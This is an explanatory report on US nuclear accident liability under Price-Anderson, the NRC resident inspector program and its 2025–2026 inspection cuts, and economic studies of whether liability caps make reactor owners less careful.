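Price-Anderson uses channeling, which means that one party's cover pays all claims, whoever caused the harm. The reactor's insurance policy protects anyone who may be liable for the accident, except the federal government. A pump manufacturer, for example, could still be legally responsible, but the owner's cover would pay on its behalf. Insurers call this economic channeling because it changes who pays but not who is legally responsible. Victims can bring their claims to the owner without working out who supplied the faulty part.

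Insurers also like channeling because it limits how much they can lose in one accident. If every supplier bought separate nuclear cover, one accident could trigger dozens of policies, and an insurer that had sold several of them could lose far more than it intended. ANI told Arceneaux and colleagues that insurers would then offer less cover to each customer. The law concentrates the risk in one policy per site and caps the total, so insurers can offer the owner more cover.

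The arrangement does not cover workers' compensation claims, claims arising from an act of war, or damage to the plant itself. People near a reactor have little other protection, because property and liability insurance policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents.

Price-Anderson protects anyone who may be liable for an accident, which on its face includes lenders, but this broad wording doesn't seem to satisfy every potential investor. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, 2026), a repost of a *Financial Times* story, describes a dispute over Japanese funding for small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. Japanese negotiators feared that their lenders could be liable for an accident. American officials told them the lenders would not be, but had not put that promise in legal terms.

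### What a victim has to prove

In the 1960s many states still required nuclear accident victims to prove that someone had been negligent. Congress left state tort law in place in 1966 but made reactor owners and their insurers agree in advance to give up certain defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence." For an accident to qualify, the NRC must find that a substantial amount of radioactive material or radiation has left the site, and that substantial damage has resulted or probably will result.

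After such an accident, a victim has to show that the released material injured them or damaged their property, and show the resulting financial loss. Defendants cannot argue that they were careful, that the victim was careless or had accepted the risk, or that they have immunity as a charity or public body. They also cannot invoke a time limit on lawsuits if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Under the 1966 law, the victim also had to sue within ten years of the accident. Congress extended that limit to twenty years in 1975 and removed it in 1988, because radiation can cause cancers that appear decades later.

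The result is close to strict liability, but only for accidents that the NRC puts in this category. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify. In other cases, defendants can still dispute fault, and most federal courts have judged their conduct by the NRC's radiation dose limits. An owner that keeps the public's exposure within those limits has generally met its duty of care. The NRC's rules therefore help determine whether victims can recover damages.

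Victims must prove causation even when the waiver applies, and this is probably the greatest remaining obstacle. The usual test is whether radiation from the accident more likely than not caused the illness. If a town that would normally have 100 cases of a certain cancer has 130 after an accident, the accident caused 30 of them, but doctors cannot tell which. Each patient has only a 23 percent chance of being among the 30, so all 130 could lose in court.

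Congress asked for a study of this problem in 1988. Two years later a presidential commission recommended paying victims in proportion to the probability that the accident caused their illness, provided that probability was above some minimum. In the imaginary town, each patient might receive 23 percent of full damages. The commission rejected relaxing the standard of proof instead, because owners would then pay for many cancers they had not caused. Congress held hearings on the report but did not adopt the recommendation.

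The 1988 amendments simplified where victims sue. After the Three Mile Island accident, people had filed more than 150 separate cases in various courts. Congress created a single federal claim, the "public liability action," and gave the federal court for the district where an accident happened authority over all such claims from that accident. Courts still decide these claims under state law, unless it conflicts with Price-Anderson. A victim's rights can therefore depend on the state. For instance, not all states allow damages for emotional distress.

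### The cap in the Supreme Court

The main constitutional challenge to the cap arose over two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina. Forty people who lived nearby, a labor union and the Carolina Environmental Study Group sued the company and the NRC. They argued that the $560 million cap could leave them without compensation after a serious accident.

A federal trial judge agreed in 1977, finding that the limit denied due process because it had no rational relation to the possible damage, tended to encourage carelessness, and gave victims nothing in return for losing the right to full damages. The judge also found that it denied victims equal protection by making a few injured people bear the cost of a benefit to the whole country.

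In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed this decision, and no justice voted to strike down the cap. The Court first held that people living near the planned plants could sue, even though the limit would matter only after an accident. It accepted the trial judge's finding that Duke Power would probably not complete the plants without Price-Anderson. The plants' ordinary operation would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation, so the law affected residents even without an accident.

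Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion held that Congress needed only a rational purpose for the limit, and that encouraging private companies to build reactors was one. It also accepted the $560 million figure because the estimated chance of a larger loss was small and Congress had promised in 1975 to do what was necessary if one happened. In response to the concern that the cap would encourage carelessness, Burger noted that it did not weaken the NRC's licensing review and that a utility would itself lose heavily in an accident.

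The Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires Congress to give victims something in exchange for the rights it removes. If it does, Burger thought Price-Anderson gave them enough: an assured fund, no need to prove fault after a serious accident, and the promise of further action. Without the law, victims might win a much larger judgment but be unable to collect it because the utility was bankrupt. This is a kind of bargain between the industry and its possible victims. The opinion does not describe owners accepting federal oversight in return for the cap.

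### Punitive damages

Another Supreme Court case concerned punitive damages. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel. In November 1974, tests over several days found plutonium on her body and then in her apartment. She died in a car crash about a week later, and her father sued over the contamination on behalf of her estate. A jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

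An appeals court overturned the punitive award. It reasoned that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, and that a state that punishes an unsafe operator is in effect regulating safety. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984). The majority found that Congress had reserved safety regulation for the federal government while assuming that injured people could still use state tort law. It relied partly on the history of Price-Anderson, in which Congress had built its system of compensation on state law. It also found that a company could pay both a federal fine and punitive damages without breaking either set of rules. The dissenters feared that juries would set their own safety standards.

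Price-Anderson did not cover Kerr-McGee's plant at the time, because the NRC did not extend the scheme to plutonium plants until 1977. But the ruling worried reactor owners and insurers. In 1988 Congress barred punitive damages against anyone for whom the United States "is obligated to make payments" under an indemnity agreement.

Courts disagree about what the ban on punitive damages means now that the government no longer indemnifies most reactors. In a 1995 case about Three Mile Island, a federal appeals court held that Congress meant only to stop the government from paying punitive damages. Victims could still seek them from the insurance and the owners' premiums, although the court thought compensation should come first if money was short. Another federal court read the ban as protecting anyone with an indemnity agreement. Arceneaux and colleagues recommended that Congress settle the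 question. Insurers would prefer a complete ban, arguing that punitive awards could give a few victims a windfall at others' expense and that the NRC already penalizes violations.

### What the insurers paid after Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island is the only major American accident that has led to payments under Price-Anderson. Two days after it began, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children within five miles of the plant to leave. The insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours. Adjusters gave families money for food, lodging and transport and asked them to return what they did not use. Families returned several thousand dollars, according to the NRC.

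The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. The litigation continued until 2003. ANI's claims records show that it paid about $41.7 million to claimants and $29.4 million in expenses, mostly for investigating and defending against claims. The frequently quoted total of $71 million therefore overstates what the public received.

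Legal costs come out of the same insurance as compensation, so a $500 million fund would provide less than $500 million for victims. From 1957 to 2018, ANI paid about $522 million on all nuclear liability claims, including some outside Price-Anderson, and about $371 million of that went to expenses. ANI argues that most of the large lawsuits had no legal basis and that it had to defend against them.

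Three Mile Island shows that insurers can distribute emergency money quickly when an accident is small and they have prepared for it. They paid evacuation costs even though the law did not clearly cover them until Congress clarified it in 1988. But the accident did not test most of the system. According to the NRC, $140 million of insurance was available at the time, so the total bill, spread over more than twenty years, used about half of the first layer. The owners of other reactors paid no retrospective premiums, no court had to divide a limited fund among victims, and Congress did not have to decide whether to pay claims above the limit.

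Japan needed much larger sums after Fukushima. The government required the plant's owner, TEPCO, to accept unlimited compensation payments and created a state-backed institution to help it pay. The institution drew on contributions from Japan's other nuclear utilities and up to 5 trillion yen in government bonds, then worth about $60 billion. Japan arranged for the other utilities to share the cost only after the accident, whereas American utilities have had to do so by law since 1975. Japan also committed public money, which American law leaves to a future vote.

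## What do resident inspectors do, and how did every plant come to have them?

Resident inspectors watch the daily work of a nuclear plant and report what they find to the NRC. They can go almost anywhere on the site, but they cannot fine the owner or order a reactor to shut down. In 1977 the NRC decided to post them, and after the Three Mile Island accident two years later it roughly doubled the number it planned.

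### From monthly visits to full-time inspectors

Before the program, inspectors traveled to plants from five regional offices. An operating reactor typically had about two inspections a month, each lasting two to five days. Greher and colleagues found that these inspectors spent about a quarter of their working time inspecting. On site, they spent only about a fifth of their time watching people work and the rest reviewing documents, so they could check test records but would seldom see a test performed.

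The two-inspector trial of 1974 to 1976 produced no clear evidence that inspectors had become less objective, but a trial that small could hardly have settled the question.

The NRC then considered four options. It could keep inspectors near clusters of sites, as in the trial, post at least one full time at each site, or inspect running reactors around the clock, with or without constant monitoring of the control room. The NRC chose one full-time inspector per site, which it expected to more than double inspectors' time on site for 30 percent more money. Round-the-clock inspection would have cost much more without making inspectors much more useful. The agency recognized that an inspector who worked alone with the same company every day was the most likely to lose objectivity. President Carter asked for resident inspectors in April 1977, and the commissioners approved the program in June.

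A House committee warned that familiarity with a plant's staff could impair an inspector's judgment, and questioned whether one person could know enough to oversee a whole plant. It asked the NRC for a progress report, which Greher and colleagues later wrote.

The NRC received funding for the program in July 1978 and planned to have 22 resident inspectors in place by September 30, but only eight had arrived by then. The NRC's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997) gives the number as 20 for fiscal year 1978, probably because it counts assignments rather than arrivals.

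After Three Mile Island, the NRC's head of inspection, Victor Stello, proposed adding one resident inspector for every reactor. In the NRC's *Unit Resident Inspectors* (1979), he wrote that confidence in owners' safety performance was "not as high as the staff would like." Stello thought the round-the-clock inspection some people had demanded would be inefficient, because plants did most of their maintenance and testing during the day. The commissioners approved an expanded program in late July 1979. The NRC planned to have 157 residents by September 1980, up from the roughly 75 it had originally scheduled.

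On September 30, 1979, the NRC had 40 residents on site against a goal of 49. It blamed the shortfall on administrative problems and the transfer of staff to work on the Three Mile Island accident. Of the 40, 28 were at operating reactors, 10 at construction sites and 2 at fuel facilities.

GAO reviewed the program that November and concluded that residents and regional inspectors working together would make inspection more effective. It was judging the program's design more than its results, since only 31 of the 64 sites with operating or nearly finished reactors had a resident by the end of the month. GAO also reported a plan for 174 residents by September 1981.

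Tight budgets kept the NRC from posting two resident inspectors at every site. A 1981 policy required at least one per site, and more at some sites depending on the plant's design and the owner's performance. Every operating site had a resident by the end of that year, and the minimum has since risen to two.

### A resident's day

A resident visits the control room, reads the operators' logbook and walks through parts of the plant. The resident might then watch a repair or a test of a backup pump, or ask workers whether they have any safety concerns. Residents also read the company's corrective action records, which list known problems and what the company is doing about them. They sometimes inspect at night or on weekends. The NRC has about 150 residents, including some at fuel plants and construction sites.

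Stello's 1979 proposal describes some of the checks. Inspectors would confirm that the valves and switches in safety systems were in the right position. They would follow a test from instrument calibration until the equipment was back in service, and calculate the results themselves. They would look for jumpers (temporary wires that bypass part of a circuit) that workers had forgotten to remove. During repairs they would watch for the wrong lubricant or an unapproved part. Mistakes like these can disable a backup system even when the paperwork lists it as ready.

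The first residents spent about 95 percent of their working time on site but only 53 percent of it inspecting, which was still about twice the share for regional inspectors. They spent another 16 percent writing up their inspections and 19 percent on other program duties, such as answering requests from NRC offices and phoning their supervisors.

Residents live near their plants, so they can also respond quickly when something goes wrong. In one early case, a reactor shut down automatically late at night and the owner called the resident at home. The resident went to the plant and told NRC headquarters that there was no serious problem, so the agency could give the press accurate information.

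The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires owners to give inspectors a rent-free private office, including heat, light and cleaning. FindLaw's copy of the rule suggests 250 square feet of space, with the NRC supplying the furniture and communication equipment. Owners must give residents "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to regular plant employees' access, once they identify themselves and meet the security and radiation rules. Plant employees may not announce an inspector's arrival. These rules matter because workers may behave differently if they know an inspector is coming. Visiting inspectors have somewhat less freedom. Under a 1980 NRC legal opinion, owners could require them to have an escort in vital areas and places with radiation or contamination.

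### The baseline program and regional specialists

Since April 2000, residents have worked within the Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced a rating system that critics found inconsistent and subjective. Every plant, however good its record, receives a baseline program of inspections in seven areas: events that could start an accident, systems that would respond to one, barriers that contain radiation, emergency planning, workers' exposure, the public's exposure, and security. Owners also report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

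Each inspection procedure sets a range for the number of samples, such as pumps, tests or rooms, that inspectors examine. They use estimates of accident risk to decide which samples matter most. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual in force since July, tells them to complete the minimum number and to consider more if, for instance, the plant is performing badly.

Residents are generalists, so regional offices send specialists in subjects such as radiation protection, welding and security, who can compare how different plants do the same work. Teams of engineers look for design errors that a resident walking through the plant might never see. Before the recent cuts, each site received one large engineering inspection and three smaller ones every four years, for an average of 280 hours a year.

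The whole baseline program took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site, roughly the hours one full-time employee works. That figure counts only direct inspection, not preparation or report writing.

### What happens to a finding

A resident's observation can lead to a reactor shutdown even if the NRC never issues an order. Suppose a resident finds a closed valve that should be open and that would have kept an emergency cooling pump from sending water to the reactor. The resident tells the control room, and the plant's operators open the valve. The plant's license sets a deadline for getting such equipment working again, and the owner must shut down the reactor if it misses that deadline.

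The resident and a supervisor in the regional office then consider whether the company broke a rule or fell short of its own standards, and whether the problem was more than minor. Owners must correct minor problems too, but the NRC generally leaves them out of its public inspection reports. Findings that are more than minor receive a color. For most reactor equipment, the color depends on how much the problem increased the chance of damage to the reactor core over a year:

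| Color | Added chance of core damage | Usual NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | No extra inspection; the owner corrects the problem |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An inspection of the cause and the correction |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection of related weaknesses |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | A wide inspection of the plant and its management |

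Suppose losing the pump for a year would add 1 in 10,000 to the chance of core damage. If the valve had been closed for 18 days, about a twentieth of a year, when the resident found it, the added chance is 1 in 200,000 and the finding is white. After three days it would have been green, and after six months yellow. Working out how long the valve was closed is therefore an important part of the investigation. Security, radiation and emergency planning findings have their own criteria.

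Regional risk analysts help with the calculation. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, managers rather than residents oversee the rating and any enforcement. If they propose a rating of white or higher, the owner can present its case before the agency makes a final decision. Such ratings are uncommon. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that inspectors made 972 findings over ten years under the procedure that checks how owners identify and correct problems, and only 12 were white.

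The NRC combines a plant's white, yellow and red findings with its performance indicators in a chart called the Action Matrix, which determines the agency's response. A single white finding usually leads to one follow-up inspection. More serious or repeated problems lead to larger inspections and meetings with senior NRC officials. The NRC does not let a plant in the worst category operate.

The NRC generally reserves fines for violations that are deliberate, mislead the agency or cause actual harm. An honest mistake with the valve would probably not lead to a fine, but one could follow if a worker signed a form saying the valve was open without checking it. Senior NRC officials can order a shutdown, effective immediately if public safety requires it.

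Residents decide for themselves which parts of the plant to visit, what work to watch, whom to question and when to warn the operators. They cannot order a repair, finalize a rating, fine the owner or close the plant, so their influence depends on what they notice and whether their managers act on it.

In January 2026, the NRC decided that a white finding would no longer count in the Action Matrix if the owner had identified the problem, though inspectors would still check the correction. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the change is meant to encourage owners to look for problems. The NRC also decided that several white findings together would no longer move a plant from the second level of the Action Matrix to the third.

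In March, the NRC approved a stricter test for what counts as more than minor. A problem must now have had an actual effect, for instance by disabling a safety system. If a worker skipped a required check of a valve but the valve happened to be open, the problem would normally be minor. The staff wanted more consistent decisions because regional offices had differed widely in how many green findings they recorded.

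The new test could make patterns harder to see. NRC managers must keep inspectors from tracking or charting minor problems, so a series of skipped checks could attract less attention than before. The skipped checks should still appear in the owner's corrective action records, which residents can read. But the staff acknowledged that fewer green findings could affect how the agency identifies weaknesses across several areas of a plant's work.

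### Training, money and independence

Some residents served in the Navy's nuclear program or worked in the industry, while others come straight from college. They train at plants and at the NRC's center in Chattanooga, Tennessee, according to the agency's *Resident Inspector Program*. They must pass an examination by a board of at least three people and take refresher courses every three years. In 1980, the agency estimated that most new inspectors needed 18 to 24 months of preparation to become senior residents. In the 1990s, though, it often had to post trainees within six months of hiring them, and they finished qualifying on the job.

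The NRC first limited residents to three years at a site. It extended the limit to five years in 1981, when high mortgage rates made moving expensive and many residents were leaving. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* reported in 1983 that a move would cost a resident $7,700 on average. The NRC had not yet forced anyone to relocate because it feared that many would resign. In 1997, the agency decided to phase in a seven-year limit, partly to save $1.75 million in moving costs. Money and recruitment drove both extensions more than evidence that inspectors could stay objective for longer. The NRC does not limit how many years a person can work as a resident across different sites.

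For a time, rapid turnover was a bigger problem than long stays. In November 1997, residents had been at their current sites for an average of 1.4 years, and senior residents for 2.1 years. In the previous fiscal year, 39 people had left the program, about 22 percent of the total. New inspectors bring a fresh perspective and have had less time to make friends at the plant, but they know less about it. The NRC created the program largely to gain detailed knowledge of each plant.

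The NRC also discourages residents from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and residents must disclose existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. Federal ethics rules bar inspectors, their spouses and their minor children from owning stock in reactor companies. Supervisors talk to residents several times a week, watch each one at work at least once a year where practicable, and assess their objectivity in a yearly review. Residents must also spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. The NRC missed its target for these inspections in 2025, which its *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026) attributes to a government shutdown.

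The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism," so an inspector who is unfairly hostile to a company also lacks objectivity. NRC managers ask plant executives for feedback about inspectors, which can expose unfair treatment but also gives the company some influence over how the NRC sees the person inspecting it.

Reactor owners pay for most of the program through fees. The NRC recovers almost all its costs by charging for licenses, inspections and other work, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Commission Loosens Rules for Faster Licensing Hearings*, a digest of federal notices. But residents are federal employees, so the owner does not pay them directly and cannot choose or dismiss them.

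### The inspection cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2024, the ADVANCE Act required the NRC to identify improvements to its inspection programs. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, went further and told the agency to revise reactor oversight "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks." That July, the NRC began telling inspectors to complete the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of an average number.

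The staff proposed larger cuts in February 2026. On March 2, Camacho (2026), in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, reported that they were part of a reorganization that would move resources toward licensing advanced reactors. The commissioners approved most of the staff's plan on March 25. Together with the cuts from 2025 and a separate plan for security, it would reduce baseline inspection by 38 percent:

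| Inspection area | Yearly hours per site before the cuts | Yearly hours in the staff's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency planning | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance indicators, correction of problems and response to events | 327 | 165 |
| **Total** | **2,018** | **1,245** |

Every large operating plant keeps at least two residents. They will spend 232 fewer hours a year on their own inspections, but will use some of that time to help with engineering, emergency planning and security inspections that regional specialists used to handle. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the memo recording the commissioners' decision, calls for extra training for residents who need it to do this work.

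The commissioners made two important changes to the staff's plan. They kept a separate team inspection of how owners correct problems, which the staff had wanted to fold into routine inspections, but reduced it to two people every three years. They also cut engineering inspections from 280 hours a year to an average of about 58, by approving 175 hours every three years instead of the 175 hours every year that the staff had proposed. The cut is worrying because engineering teams look for the hidden faults that residents are least likely to find.

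The staff's main argument was that plants have become safer. The yearly number of precursors (events or equipment failures that could have led to a serious accident) fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. Since 2020, reactors have had about half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in the first five years of the Reactor Oversight Process. These measures are more persuasive than a fall in green findings, which depends partly on how inspectors judge minor problems. But plants improved while receiving about 2,000 hours of inspection a year, so these measures cannot show whether 1,245 hours would be enough.

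The staff acknowledged that the NRC might miss some hidden faults and take longer to notice that a plant was getting worse. Someone at the agency formally dissented from the new test for minor problems, but the NRC has not published the dissent. Morgan Lewis expected the March changes to begin with the next inspection cycle, because the agency first had to rewrite its procedures. The staff aims to finish assessing the effects of the changes by December 2028.

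The agency also had a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026. That figure covers the whole agency and does not show how many inspectors left. Seven resident offices fell below 90 percent of their intended staffing in 2025, although staffing had improved from previous years. The NRC has since proposed a wider overhaul of its licensing and oversight regulations, as Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported.

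### The liability cap is harder to change than inspection

The Price-Anderson scheme now runs to the end of 2065, and Congress would have to pass another law to end the liability cap sooner. Inspection is much easier to change because the commissioners can do it by a vote. They voted to create the resident program in 1977 and to cut baseline inspection in 2026.

Future changes may not need a vote. In January 2026, the commissioners decided that the staff could generally revise the Reactor Oversight Process and would only need to inform them, sometimes in notes that the NRC does not always publish. A majority of commissioners can still decide a particular change themselves. The staff can also restore inspections this way if safety gets worse.

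The staff's 2026 review assumed that large operating plants would keep two residents, but the NRC has not decided whether advanced reactors need any. An advanced reactor could therefore operate for its entire life with limited liability and no resident inspector.

Congress can make an inspection harder to remove by writing it into law. The Atomic Energy Act requires security evaluations at least every three years, including exercises in which a mock force attacks the plant. When the NRC halved its security inspection effort in April 2026, it kept these exercises but reduced them to one per inspection. After the current three-year cycle, owners will conduct the exercises themselves while NRC inspectors watch.

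## Does a liability limit make reactor owners less careful?

A liability cap weakens an owner's financial reason to prevent a large accident, but nobody has measured how much less care American owners take because of it. In a 2002 article in *Regulation*, the economist Anthony Heyes found little or no hard evidence on the question. Most of the work consists of models, and their results depend heavily on what the owner would have lost without a cap.

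### What an owner stands to lose

In the standard argument, an owner weighs two costs: what it spends on safety, and the chance of an accident multiplied by what it would then have to pay. If *s* is yearly safety spending and *p(s)* is the yearly chance of an accident at that level of spending, the owner chooses *s* to minimize:

*s* + *p(s)* × (the smallest of the harm, the firm's assets and the cap)

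The public would be better off if the owner counted the whole harm instead. Suppose a new backup system would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The system removes a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000, so it is worth one 20,000th of the loss that each party would suffer:

| Whose loss | Loss in an accident | Yearly value of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Society's | $100 billion | $5 million |
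| An owner's, with $10 billion in assets and no cap | $10 billion | $500,000 |
| The same owner's, with a cap of $500 million | $500 million | $25,000 |

If the system cost $300,000 a year, the owner would buy it only without the cap. If it cost $2 million, the owner would refuse it with or without the cap, although the benefit to society would be well above the cost. In this example, the owner's interest differs from the public's mostly because the owner can lose no more than its assets, and the cap widens the gap a little.

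The table leaves out the loss of the reactor itself. Suppose the plant makes up half of the owner's $10 billion. An accident destroys the plant whether or not liability is capped, so an owner with a cap loses $5.5 billion, and the backup system is worth $275,000 a year to that owner instead of $25,000.

Losses of this kind were much larger than the public's claims after Three Mile Island. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, report that cleaning up the damaged reactor would cost an estimated $1 billion. The owner, General Public Utilities, also arranged $412 million of credit to buy replacement power. State regulators did not let the company earn a return on the undamaged reactor next door until it restarted in October 1985. The insurers paid the public about $42 million.

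The prospect of losing the plant gives a reactor's owner a good reason to prevent a meltdown but little reason to limit the harm to the public if one happens, because a ruined reactor costs its owner about the same whether the public loses $1 billion or $100 billion. Heyes and Liston-Heyes point out in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) that a liability cap has the same weakness, because damage above the cap costs the owner nothing. A cap is therefore most likely to reduce spending on things that protect the neighbors more than the reactor, such as a stronger containment building or better evacuation plans.

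Regulation can make up for a weak incentive to be careful. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2020), in *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety*, describe reducing moral hazard as the general purpose of the government's authority over reactors. The NRC may require a precaution that an owner would like to skip. But rules leave some choices to the owner. In a Canadian court case of the 1990s over a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter testified that the utility Ontario Hydro had discretion over safety even under regulation, and that it looked for cheaper alternatives. Winter concluded that the cap made an accident more likely, but could not say whether by 13 percent or 35 percent.

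### When bankruptcy already limits what an owner pays

Defenders of caps can reply with Trout's argument for a high cap backed by compulsory insurance. An owner with $10 billion can lose no more than that, whether its liability is capped at $50 billion or unlimited.

Whether the insurance makes the owner more careful depends on how the insurer sets premiums. If the insurer can see the owner's precautions and price them exactly, the backup system cuts the premium for $50 billion of cover by $2.5 million a year, five times what the system was worth to the uninsured owner. But if the insurer charges every owner the same, the system saves nothing on premiums. The owner has less reason to buy the system than an uninsured owner would, because the insurer would pay claims that would otherwise come out of the owner's assets.

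The reply also fails if the limit is lower than the owner's assets. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, summarizes Rothwell's *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* (2002) as finding that many reactor owners were then worth less than the Price-Anderson limit, so ordinary liability would have produced less money for victims. But for an owner worth $50 billion, today's limit of $16.3 billion removes the threat of having to pay larger damages.

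Studies of environmental damage in other industries have found that companies with few assets take less care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites these studies, including Judson Boomhower's study of drilling companies, which also found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the conclusion, but other people conducted the studies.

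However, the economist Randolph Beard argued that safety is cheaper for a company that expects to go bankrupt after an accident, because the money it spends on precautions would otherwise go to the victims if an accident happened. The effect is tiny for rare disasters. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000, a $1 million precaution effectively costs the company $100 less.

The reply applies only partly to Price-Anderson, because ANI insures only the first $500 million and the retrospective premiums above that do not depend on how well a reactor is run. An owner with one reactor would owe $165.9 million in these premiums after an accident there, so the backup system would save it about $8,300 a year on average.

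Another defense of caps, from an economist quoted by Econlib (2016), is that if owners fully compensated victims, too many people and businesses would settle near reactors. At best, this supports paying victims less than their full losses. The owner could still be charged the full amount, with the government collecting the difference.

### Flat premiums and slow upgrades

In a 1987 study, Dubin and Rothwell tested how retrospective premiums might affect when reactor owners installed safety equipment. After Three Mile Island, the NRC told owners to install computer displays of important safety data, improve their emergency procedures and set up emergency response centers. It set no common deadline, so an owner could install the equipment early and reduce its risk sooner, or wait for the price to fall as other owners went first.

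Dubin and Rothwell modeled how long a profit-seeking utility would wait. They assumed that the equipment would reduce the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03 percent to 0.027 percent and would cost the first buyers $17 million, half of which would then fall by 10 percent a year. They varied the maximum retrospective premium, and also considered a discount for reactors that had the equipment:

| Maximum premium per reactor | Wait with equal premiums | Wait with a 30 percent discount |
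|---|---|---|
| $5 million, the maximum at the time | 3.81 years | 3.64 years |
| $65 million | 3.58 years | 1.65 years |
| $105 million | 3.43 years | 0.54 years |

When every owner paid the same premium, multiplying it by 21 brought installation forward by less than five months. With the discount, installation came almost three years sooner. The premium's design mattered more than its size because an equal premium mostly covers accidents that the owner paying it cannot prevent.

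A Senate bill of the time would have let the NRC charge less for safer reactors, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. In 1988, Congress set a maximum of $63 million, close to the middle row of the table, with no discount for safer reactors.

These waiting times come from a model with many assumed inputs, not from observed behavior. The model also assumes that customers would not pay the retrospective premiums through their electricity bills. If state regulators let an owner pass the cost on, even a discounted premium would have less effect. In separate work on actual installations, Dubin and Rothwell found that utilities with more long shutdowns from breakdowns and mistakes installed the displays sooner. They took this as a sign that owners respond to risk, but the NRC may have pushed the troubled plants harder.

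### How much the cap is worth to owners

Economists usually measure the cap's value as an implied subsidy, meaning the extra premium an owner would pay if it had to insure against all the damage it might cause. Some defenders of Price-Anderson deny that this is a subsidy, because the government has never paid a claim above the limit. Heyes answers in *Regulation* that if the government paid for a driver's car insurance, the driver would benefit whether or not they crashed.

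The main estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred:

| Estimate | Main evidence | Value per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, 1990 | Insurance premiums and the NRC's estimate of the worst accident | $60 million before 1982; $22 million after the 1988 amendments |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1998 | The same, with the insurance terms corrected | $13.3 million before the amendments; $2.3 million after |
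| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | Engineering studies of accidents at two plants | $600,000 |

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy as the average damage above the liability limit. They used what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover as an indication of how often smaller accidents might happen, and the NRC's estimate for the worst accident. They then fitted a curve of probability against damage between those two points and used it to calculate the average. The subsidy fell after 1988 because the higher limit left less damage above it.

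Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) showed, in a comment under the same title, that Dubin and Rothwell had misunderstood the insurance. The policy covered the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell thought it covered only accidents that did less than $160 million of damage in total. Part of the premium therefore paid for large accidents, so the same premium implied a lower risk. The correction reduced the estimated subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

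Even the corrected figure is hard to reconcile with its inputs. Heyes and Liston-Heyes put the yearly chance of an accident costing $10 billion or more at 8 in 10 million. For such rare accidents to account for a $2.3 million subsidy, they would have to do almost $3 trillion of damage on average. Either the fitted curve gives enormous weight to accidents far more damaging than the usual estimates, or it does not pass through both of the points it was meant to fit.

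Heyes later disclaimed much of the estimate's precision. The method assumes that the insurer knows the true risk and sets the premium accordingly, but Heyes wrote that insurers and economists were equally ignorant. He did not think the 1998 estimate was closer to the truth than the one it corrected. His article also gives the 1998 subsidy as 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, which must be an error, because $2.3 million a year comes to about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor.

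The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* estimated the subsidy from the liability limit using the likelihood and harm of accidents rather than insurance premiums. It took the chance of a deadly accident from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and inferred the injuries and property damage from an Energy Department model of a release at Limerick, near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. The office concluded that the subsidy was probably less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant, but warned against treating its figure as precise.

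That warning is justified, because the published numbers are inconsistent. The office expected a $500 billion accident three times in 100 million years, which averages $15,000 a year, not the published $600,000. The accident would have to happen about 120 times in that period to average $600,000 a year. Both figures are still below the $6 million a year that would add 1 percent to the cost of power.

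The estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how likely the worst accidents are or how much damage they would do. In Heyes and Liston-Heyes's calculations for a Canadian reactor, changing the assumed worst case from $1 billion to $100 billion, and its yearly chance from one in a million to one in 100,000, raised the estimated subsidy from 0.67 million to 208 million Canadian dollars a year.

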